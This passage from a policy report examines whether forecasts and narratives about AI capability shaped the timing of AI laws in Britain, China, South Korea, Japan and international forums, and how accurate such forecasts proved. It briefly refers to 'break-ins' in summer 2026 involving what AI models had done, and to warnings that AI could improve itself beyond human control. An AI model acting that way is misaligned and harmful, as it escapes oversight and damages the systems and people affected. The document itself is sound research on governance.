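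The same compromise might work in Congress, and the Obernolte–Trahan bill already contains most of it. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests that the change could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump would still have to sign any bill, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto. If he insists on preemption, Congress's first AI safety law could also cancel the states' laws.

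## What did Britain, China, South Korea and Japan do with the same forecasts?

In November 2023 Britain, China, South Korea and Japan all signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". China already had binding rules on generative AI by then. South Korea's general AI law took effect in January 2026. Japan passed a law in 2025 that promotes AI and carries no fines, and Britain still has no AI act.

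Most of the companies behind the best-known forecasts are American, so the US government can regulate them at home. Britain, South Korea and Japan mostly buy their most advanced models from abroad. China keeps the leading American chatbots out and relies on its own companies.

### Britain's warnings

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given a week before Britain's summit at Bletchley Park, Rishi Sunak said that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, people could lose control of it completely. But he concluded that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

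Sunak's warning led Britain to create an institution sooner, rather than a law. He complained that only the companies were testing the safety of their models, and announced the AI Safety Institute, a government body to test them too. In terms of the Collingridge dilemma, the institute would give the government earlier knowledge but no more control. Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford objected, in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), that researchers had already done much to map AI's main social and ethical risks. His objection was a good one on subjects such as bias in hiring software, but weaker on biological weapons, where the institute's tests would supply much of the evidence.

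In its June 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models, and it won the election. The King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's planned laws, repeated the intention but listed no bill. Ministers then repeatedly delayed the legislation, and neither of the reasons reported by the Guardian depended on what AI would be able to do. The newspaper reported in February 2025 that ministers wanted to stay in step with the Trump administration, and in June that they were planning a broader bill that would also deal with copyright.

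In September 2026 a UK government spokesperson said ministers should not assume existing law would always be enough as AI improved (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). But Breese found that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover (*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026).

Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave a more urgent warning on 30 November, saying that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" as AI came closer to building itself without human control (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He based this on talks with the leaders of AI companies and with Sunak's testing body, now called the AI Security Institute. The institute had told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof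 they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

Burnham's remedy is an international agreement. Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
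- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted such principles agreed before a dedicated British AI bill. This order is hard to reconcile with his warning, because if AI may soon improve itself beyond anyone's control, an agreement reached in 2027, which countries might then have to write into their own laws, could come too late. The best argument for his approach is that a British law could not stop a company in California from building such a system.

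Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made a similar argument on 6 December. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. According to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026), he feared that Britain would lose access to the newest models. Officials also worried that a new regulator might cause the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American systems. Sunak had boasted of this privileged access in 2023 as a sign of the companies' trust, but by 2026 the wish to keep it had become a reason not to regulate them.

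There is little evidence so far that companies would withdraw. The EU has had binding duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, and the leading American developers still sell there. Britain is a smaller market, though, and easier to abandon. Liam Byrne, a Labour member of parliament, replied that Parliament could set the terms for AI sold in Britain. It could also regulate Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

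The British government is less opposed to new powers than Reynolds suggested. Elle Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reports that in October the government added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it, the clause could serve as a kind of enabling law, which lets an authority make binding rules later without a new act. Ministers could then wait for clearer evidence before making rules.

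### China's rules for what people see

China's first binding AI rules came before the warnings of 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, worked with other agencies to write rules for recommendation algorithms, which choose what appears in a person's feed. These took effect on 1 March 2022. Rules on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated or AI-altered text, images, voices and video, followed on 10 January 2023.

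China's regulator published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the final version took effect on 15 August. The draft would have required companies to ensure that their systems' output was true and accurate. The final version only required them to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempted research not offered to the public.

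The official reasons for China's rules were to protect national security and the public interest and to support the healthy development of AI. Providers must respect "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. None of this depends on a forecast of AI capability, because a chatbot that discusses the Tiananmen Square killings, for example, is already a problem for the Communist Party.

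Forecasts played a larger part in China's industrial plans. The 2017 national AI plan, which aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, also called for an initial system of AI laws and regulations by 2025 and a fuller one by 2030. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024.

In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and asked officials to speed up work on laws. The legislative plans published the next month no longer listed the general AI law, without explanation, and included only legislative work for AI's "healthy development". In August the State Council set a target for AI agents and similar products to reach more than 70 per cent of users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

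Officials may have feared that a general law would slow Chinese companies just after DeepSeek showed they could compete with American ones. They also needed such a law less than most governments do, because the regulator can write binding rules in months without going through the legislature. Its rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, and that December it proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities. China was therefore among the first countries to regulate particular uses of AI, although it postponed a general law.

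### South Korea's fines

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, after merging 19 bills. It had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law only twelve days earlier, so the parties had probably settled most of the act's content before the crisis.

The stated aims of South Korea's act include protecting people's rights and strengthening national competitiveness. The science ministry presented it as a step towards making the country one of the world's top three AI powers. American politicians usually cite national advantage as a reason to avoid rules, but South Korean officials argued that clear rules would help the industry, since companies could plan their investments and the public would trust their products.

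The act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell people when a product uses generative AI or "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used in health care, hiring and lending. They must also manage the risks of high-impact systems. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations have further safety duties if the models meet certain other conditions. When the act took effect, the ministry said that no existing model met all the conditions, so these duties applied only to possible future models.

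The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose any for at least a year, to give companies time to prepare. In the EU, where companies were also unprepared, lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules themselves. South Korea kept its date and delayed only the fines, so its companies already have legal duties but face little risk if they break them.

Shim (2026), in *한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*, reported that Amazon's cloud business held up South Korea's year of guidance as an example for other countries. Amazon has an interest in lenient enforcement. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) reports that six months after the act took effect, businesses were still concerned about how to tell which systems count as high-impact. The act's first amendments, in effect from 21 July 2026, dealt with other matters. They told public bodies to consider AI products first when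 buying, and provided support for people who have difficulty using AI.

In August the South Korean government published national AI ethics principles with three core values and seven guidelines. Experts quoted in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) said the principles were closer to a declaration of values than to enforceable rules.

### Japan's worry about using too little AI

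Japan also considered binding rules. In February 2024, a group of legislators from the governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed safety duties for developers of the most powerful models, with penalties for breaking them.

A year later the government's expert council recommended a much lighter approach, relying on existing laws and voluntary measures as far as possible and adding regulation only where those were not enough. The council reported that Japan lagged behind other countries in developing and using AI, and that many Japanese people were anxious about AI. In a government survey for 2023, about 9 per cent of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46 per cent in the United States and 56 per cent in China.

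Japan's parliament passed the AI promotion act on 28 May 2025, and it was fully in force by 1 September. Under the act, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and advise the companies, but the act has no fines. The government's stated goal was to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

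The Japanese government based its case more on the country's current position than on a forecast. The survey showed that few people used AI, but not that regulation was the cause, since Japan had no AI law at the time. If anxiety was keeping people from using AI, stricter rules might have encouraged them to use it. South Korean officials made a similar argument about trust.

Japan responded to warnings about advanced AI through diplomacy. As 2023 chair of the G7, a group of rich democracies, it led the Hiroshima AI Process. This process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of the most advanced systems, released two days before the Bletchley summit.

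### Declarations from Bletchley to Bridgetown

Business Recorder, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley agreement, which recognised a "need for international action". At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or release any model whose risks they could not keep within limits they would set themselves. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, and Britain complained that the text did too little on national security.

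The United Nations (UN) was slower to take up the subject. In 2025 its General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI's future could not be left to "the whims of a few billionaires", according to UN India (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reported that the panel warned at the Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva that July, that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. Guterres said that the door was "still open" but would "not stay open long", according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika.

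On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres finally set a deadline, asking governments to develop a framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He wanted it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and help for countries that lack the means to apply it (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). The deadline was not based on a forecast of what AI would do by late 2027. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet it.

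Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, went further than Reynolds on what a buyer can demand, saying that the ability to cut off a model in an emergency "has to be a condition of the sale". President Emmanuel Macron of France likewise wanted companies to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before entering a market. By then 18 heads of state and government had signed the call, which sets no deadlines. A company could stop selling to Barbados more easily than to Britain, so Mottley's demand would be stronger if many countries made it together.

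The four governments' choices up to early December 2026 were as follows.

| Country | Narrative in official documents | Date | Form of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Warning that people could lose control of AI, first as an unlikely extreme (2023) and then as a tipping point coming closer (2026) | No date for an AI act; international agreement sought in 2027 | Existing laws and voluntary testing |
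| China | Promise of world leadership by 2030, alongside concern about what people see online now | March 2022, January 2023 and August 2023; general law off the plans from 2025 | Binding agency rules for particular uses |
| South Korea | Promise of a place among the top three AI powers, helped by public trust | January 2026; no fines for at least a year | General act with small fines |
| Japan | Promise of catching up in developing and using AI | September 2025 | Promotion act without fines |

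## Do the narratives cause the timing, or only accompany it?

Claims about AI's future and laws about AI have both multiplied since 2022, so it is easy to find a claim that came shortly before any given law. A capability narrative caused a law's date only if the date would have been different had nobody made or believed the claim. Nobody can rerun 2023 without the warnings, so the evidence has to be indirect. Three tests are useful:

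1. Timing test: did a date move after the narrative changed, although no new harm had occurred?
2. Document test: do speeches, minutes or legal texts show officials relying on a forecast when they chose the date? Officials often give respectable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds, so a remark that embarrasses the speaker is better evidence than a polished preamble.
3. Comparison test: did similar governments that believed different narratives choose different dates? If they believed the same thing and still chose different dates, something else made the difference.

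### Applying the tests

- The Fermi reactor passes the document test best, because a commissioner openly gave the atomic programme's importance as a reason not to wait for safety answers. Officials also cited a race with the Soviet Union for the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, but the Soviet hydrogen device was a real event as well as a story.
- The recombinant DNA bills seem to pass the timing test, since they stalled after scientists lowered their estimates of the danger. The same scientists were lobbying hard that summer, however, so either cause could have been enough.
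- The genetic discrimination act passes the document test, because its findings cite public fear and promised treatments. It fails the timing test, because the Senate had been ready since 2003 and the bill moved only after the House changed hands.
- Nanotechnology's trillion-dollar forecast came after the American funding programme had begun, and the later rules waited for definitions and data. Stories about grey goo probably did hasten the British inquiry of 2003, which led to no law of its own.
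- EU legislators wrote a forecast about computation into the AI Act as a threshold, and the Commission named the company heads behind its 2025 prediction of human-like reasoning. But that prediction concerned the budget, and the recitals to the 2026 postponement contain no forecast.
- California passes the timing test better than any other AI case, because Newsom vetoed one bill and signed another a year later with no catastrophe in between. A new expert report had strengthened the case for acting, but the second bill was also much weaker.
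- Trump revoked Biden's AI order after the official narrative had shifted from danger to dominance, but the president had changed too. His June 2026 order followed a demonstration of what Claude Mythos Preview could already do, so a forecast alone did not prompt it.
- Sunak announced Britain's testing institute in the same speech as his warning, which is good evidence that one led to the other. The AI bill that Labour promised slipped for reasons unrelated to AI's capabilities.
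- China, South Korea and Japan signed the same warning as Britain at Bletchley, and the four governments went on to make very different choices about when to legislate. That counts against the idea that a shared warning sets the date.

Interviews can supply what official documents leave out. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) quotes officials in North Carolina, one of whom thought AI was "coming either way" while another said that "the first states to organize are the ones who are going to win". These beliefs helped produce an AI council and a roadmap, but not a statute. Two bills with enforcement provisions are still in committee, and legislators have not voted down either one. Officials worried that a statute would have to survive a legal challenge, perhaps from the federal government.

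Written submissions to governments are easier to find than the reasons for a decision. Oldenburg and Papyshev report that Bakiner (2023) analysed 302 responses to the draft AI Act and found competing ideas about what AI is and how far law can steer it. These responses are evidence of what people told the Commission, but they don't establish why its officials chose a date.

Across these cases, the effect of narratives is easiest to see in measures that a few people can take quickly, such as an inquiry, an institute, a council or a permit. A binding law needs many more people to agree, and each may have a different reason to hurry or delay.

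### The rival explanations

Accidents have prompted safety laws in many industries, but the EU, South Korea, California and New York all adopted their AI laws before the break-ins of summer 2026, so the break-ins can explain only later regulation.

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht gives three reasons why incidents may change less than campaigners hope. Near-misses rarely make headlines. Investigators may discover that AI was involved only after public attention has moved on. And the incident that does cause an outcry may concern a side issue, which then takes over the debate. The second problem did not arise in 2026, because the companies disclosed what their models had done. The midterm elections give the third some support, because voters' anger was largely about data centres, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026).

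People also have to interpret an incident before they can use it to justify a law, and Amodei and Trump interpreted the summer's break-ins in opposite ways. Accidents and narratives therefore often affect the timing of regulation together, so the whole effect should not be credited to either.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). But companies spend more when they expect a law, so the rise may be as much a result of growing pressure to regulate as a cause of delay. The companies also want different things, and some favour more oversight.

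Campaign money has had a poor return so far. Political funds backed by the AI and cryptocurrency industries spent $250 million on the 2026 midterms, most of it from the cryptocurrency industry. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the money spent in competitive races supported losing candidates. The AI funds' biggest general election bet also failed, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

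Lobbying removed the strictest duties from the Californian and New York bills, so it clearly affects what a law contains. It is harder to treat lobbying as an alternative explanation to narratives, because lobbyists need an argument, and the race with China is one of their main ones. Lobbying would be a competing explanation only if the same spending would have worked just as well with any other argument.

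A change of government explains sudden reversals better than anything else. It accounts for the end of Biden's order and much of the timing of the genetic discrimination act. But winning an election on a promise to legislate does not guarantee a law, as Labour's missing AI bill shows. Parties also adopt narratives and carry them into office. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) traces how American AI policymaking, which at first appeared bipartisan, became divided by party. Once "dominance" is a Republican theme, a Republican victory changes the government and its narrative at the same time.

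Governments compete for companies, investment and military advantage whether or not anyone calls it a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that China's lenient rules may give its AI companies a short-term advantage over European and American ones. On this view, Beijing and Washington have both held back from regulating for similar reasons. But competition does not always delay regulation, as South Korea's act shows.

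Trump's order against state AI laws, justified by the race with China, shows that such an argument can quickly lose its effect without legal force. The order at first discouraged state legislators, but the Justice Department did not bring the lawsuits it had threatened, and lawmakers came to see the order as ineffective, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*.

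Unfinished technical standards best explain the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules, although they do not explain every change made at the same time. Disagreement over a definition similarly delayed the regulation of nanomaterials. Late standards cannot explain the absence of a law in Britain or Washington, because neither had passed one that depended on them.

Governments that could use powers they already had responded to ChatGPT sooner, so their speed is weak evidence of how alarmed they were. One analyst counted the days between ChatGPT's release and each government's response. Italy's data protection authority blocked the chatbot after about 120 days, using existing privacy law. China's generative AI rules took effect after 258 days, and Biden signed his executive order on AI after 334. The EU, which was writing a new act, reached a political agreement after 373 days and applied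 its first rules much later. Four responses are too few for a firm conclusion, and they differ greatly in ambition.

### Counting laws, bills and news stories

The same analyst combined news articles from GDELT, a worldwide news database, with Google search data and a hand-compiled list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. AI events averaged 0.15 per month before ChatGPT's release and 1.00 per month afterwards. News coverage was unusually positive during that rise, which does not fit the idea that only alarming stories lead to regulation. News volume did not improve predictions of regulatory activity once the analyst controlled for search interest.

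The statistical tests could not show whether public attention led to regulation or whether attention, laws and new capabilities simply rose together. This is hard to settle because the data contain only one large jump, and anything else that rose in late 2022 would appear to explain it. ChatGPT was also a working product that millions of people could try, so its release changed what people knew about AI as well as what others were predicting.

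Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, gives a participant's view of the same period. Advocates of AI safety saw a chance to legislate after ChatGPT, before most of the dangerous capabilities existed. Warnings about AI-designed pathogens made some decision-makers more worried than later evidence justified, and the advocates lost credibility when that evidence arrived. If this account is right, the warnings reached officials and first raised, then lowered, their sense of urgency. Leicht does not name the officials, so the account is hard to check.

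Studies of American state legislatures have much more data, but they measure party, income and procedure and leave out what legislators believed about future AI:

| Study | Data | What went with more activity or success |
|---|---|---|
| Denford and colleagues | 385 state bills, January 2023 to October 2025 | More bills in younger, Democratic-leaning states and in rich states with Democratic governors |
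| Khan and colleagues | 1,419 state bills, 2017 to 2026 | Referral to a specialist committee for a floor vote; support across parties for enactment |
| Parinandi and colleagues | State AI policies and legislators' votes | Less policymaking where unemployment and inflation were rising; more Democratic support for consumer protection |

*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) looks for combinations of conditions that distinguish active states from inactive ones. *The Bottleneck in AI Governance* (Khan, Akengin and colleagues) models reaching a vote and becoming law as separate hurdles. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) also examines economic conditions and individual votes.

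These results make narratives a poor explanation for differences between states, since legislators in California and Idaho could read the same warnings. But narratives could still explain the national trend. Khan and colleagues report that the number of state AI bills has grown more than 35-fold since 2017, and party and income have not changed nearly enough to account for that.

Party also matters less when the harm is already familiar. Tech Policy Press's *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026) reports that California and New York, both under Democratic control, passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. In 2026, six Democratic-controlled and eight Republican-controlled states passed similar laws.

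### What AI specialists saw in Britain

In the doctoral thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (University of Edinburgh, 2023), Galanos studied how hype and governance affected each other in the years before most AI laws. Galanos compared documents from earlier AI booms with 25 interviews with specialists based in Britain. The thesis covers the uncertain years from 2017 to 2019, as well as 2020 and 2021, when long-term investment settled and regulation approached.

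Galanos found that few AI specialists had taken part in the debates that shaped government policy. Well-known people without technical expertise had done more to present AI as a utopia or a catastrophe. The specialists feared that hype would raise hopes and fears that their research could not fulfil, but many admitted exaggerating slightly to win funding.

According to Galanos, by the end of the period governments understood AI as a narrow technical field that had little to do with replicating intelligence. So the grand claims may have helped put AI on the agenda without deciding what the policies covered. But the interviewees were researchers and developers, so their view of what influenced ministers is second-hand.

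### Do short timelines make people want laws?

If forecasts led to laws by alarming voters, people who read that powerful AI was close should want more government action. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. They randomly assigned people to read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no forecast.

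UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) found that reading any forecast made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment caused by technology. Shorter timelines generally did not raise that concern further, and none of the forecasts changed support for limits on automation, job retraining or a universal basic income. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing a job, and the researchers suggest that people may have found it more believable (UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025)). The finding on policy support agrees with three earlier experiments by Zhang, in which raising awareness of automation did not increase support for preparing workers for it (Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019)).

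The experiment concerned jobs, so it does not show whether a forecast of AI-assisted weapons would affect support for safety laws. It also measured the effect of reading one short text, whereas politicians may hear the same forecast for years.

A related dispute is whether stories about extinction distract people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about either catastrophe, present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. Catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

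Reading about catastrophe did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The effect disappeared in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

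*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) likewise concluded that the evidence for distraction was weak, since attention to current problems had held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. But a legislature has limited time and staff, and can neglect one bill for another even if voters' concerns have not changed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not settle how institutions distribute money, expertise and attention.

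People can change their minds more after a longer discussion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026 about a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and a fifth lowered them. The participants had chosen to attend and there was no control group, so the results are weak evidence about the public. But they suggest that a newly elected legislator might be easier to persuade than an experienced one.

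Public opinion may not be what holds laws back, since governments with very different laws face publics with fairly similar wishes. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a December 2025 experiment in which people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States compared ways of governing AI. They strongly supported regulation, generally put safety ahead of innovation and preferred public rules to self-regulation by companies. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs.

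Experiments on officials would be more useful, but even basic surveys of them are scarce. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, and it asked 690 local officials mainly about adopting technologies such as self-driving cars.

### How far the older cases carry over

Nuclear power is the case least like AI in one important respect, because the American government owned the technology. Grand promises about nuclear power therefore created pressure for a law to let companies in. AI companies need no such permission, so similar promises give them a reason to ask that there be no law at all. The comparison still holds for how officials behave once they have committed themselves to a technology's success, as the Fermi permit shows.

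Definitions were also easier in some older fields. An inspector can recognise a reactor, and the biologists at Asilomar could list the experiments that worried them. Nanotechnology is closer to AI because its definition is disputed. But a nanomaterial's size stays fixed once measured, whereas a developer can make a model more capable after its initial training without crossing a compute threshold.

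Because AI can change quickly, lawmakers depend more on forecasts than they did with reactors or nanomaterials, but they also find out sooner when a forecast was wrong. A reactor took years to build, so regulators had some time to correct a mistake before the reactor started running. The nanomaterial rules of 2018 still covered substances that companies had been selling for decades. With AI, a new kind of system can appear while legislators are still drafting the law, as happened in the EU.

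Withholding grants was the main sanction behind the genetics guidelines, but it would have little effect on frontier AI, because companies and their investors pay for most of it. Those companies have to keep both investors' and politicians' expectations high, so a promise made to investors may also reach legislators, even if nobody intended it as an argument about law.

The choice of cases may also exaggerate how often claims about a technology's future lead to political fights over rules. People remember nuclear power, genetics and nanotechnology because each became important or provoked a famous argument, while technologies that attracted great claims and then faded rarely appear in such comparisons. A fair test would list technologies that attracted grand claims, including the forgotten ones, and count how many got laws and when.

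Politicians choose their precedents too. Von der Leyen cited atomic energy and aviation at Bletchley to argue for acting fast. But the history of American aviation could also support a slower approach. Congress passed the first federal safety law in 1926, 23 years after the first powered flight, and the industry had asked for it because passengers would not trust unsafe aircraft.

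## How accurate have forecasts of AI capability been?

Experts in surveys and panels have usually expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. People who made the boldest dated forecasts have often expected advances too soon, and company leaders have made both kinds of error. Some of the claims that reached politicians can't be assessed because they contained nothing specific enough to check.

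### Company leaders

In June 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems able to "figure out novel insights", and that robots able to do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. Fortune (2025) reported that some readers accused him of shameless hype. The forecast about novel insights came true. In November 2026 the computer scientist Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues posted an algorithm that settled a decades-old question about finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (Scott Aaronson's blog, November 2026). The forecast about robots is not yet due.

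Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a shorter-term forecast that was less accurate. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, without specifying whose code he meant. Six months later this was plainly untrue of programmers in general, though it was becoming true inside Anthropic. By 2026 the company's engineers were mostly directing AI and reviewing its code instead of typing code themselves. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, each of them was contributing about eight times as many lines a day as before, though the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain.

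Amodei and Altman both benefit when investors expect a lot from AI, so one would expect their forecasts to be too optimistic. Amodei's forecast about code was, but Altman's was not. Two forecasts are a small sample, and the forecast that mattered most to governments, that AGI would arrive within five years, cannot yet be judged. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues noted in *AI 2027* (April 2025) that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all made that prediction.

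Even in 2030 people will probably disagree about whether AGI has arrived. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report for EU policymakers, collected definitions of a similar term, "transformative" AI. These range from effects that AI already has to a change as large as the industrial revolution, and one of Microsoft's thresholds was $100 billion in profit. A forecaster can therefore pick a convenient definition after the date has passed, much as a generous count helped the trillion-dollar forecast for nanotechnology come true.

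### Surveys and tournaments

Surveys of AI researchers were probably the most respectable forecasts available to legislatures. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked several hundred researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of this by about 2061. The 2022 survey put the date at about 2060. A year later, after ChatGPT's release, a survey of 2,778 researchers put it at 2047, thirteen years earlier.

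The wording of the question mattered even more. In the 2023 survey, researchers also estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their answer was 2116. The same group gave an earlier date for machines doing every task, which is hard to reconcile with 2116 because a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. Researchers' answers also tend to imply later dates when they are asked how likely something is by a given year than when they are asked in which year it will become likely. A minister could have accurately quoted either the task date or the job date, and the two would have supported opposite conclusions about urgency.

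In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median "superforecaster" (someone with an unusually good record of forecasting other subjects) expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median AI specialist expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Experts have also been too optimistic. In early 2025 the evaluator METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers did some of their usual tasks with AI tools and some without. Economists and machine-learning specialists predicted that the tools would save nearly 40 per cent of the time, but the programmers took 19 per cent longer with them. That result also became outdated quickly. METR (2026) reported in February that newer models seemed to speed programmers up, but it no longer trusted its method,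 partly because many programmers did not want to work without AI.

The best test of one-year forecasts comes from a survey that the AI Digest, an education project, opened at the end of 2024. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the answers of 421 people with the results a year later:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
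| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competition problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

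The forecasts of test scores were good, partly because the organisers updated the starting figures after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the FrontierMath score to 24 per cent. Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were less accurate. The forecasters also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did. Some had assumed that companies would be reluctant to report dangerous abilities.

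Although half of the forecasters expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, the group underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half. They overestimated public concern about AI, however, which matters for the argument that alarming progress will lead voters to demand a law.

The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions since 2018. It counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong, though an outside grader might be stricter.

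### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company fully automates its programming and reaches superintelligence during 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later, which the title made easy to miss.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed the 2025 predictions of the AI 2027 scenario, which they helped write. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best model would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. The scenario also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals,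 whereas the actual gap between the top American companies was two months at most. In July they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 per cent.

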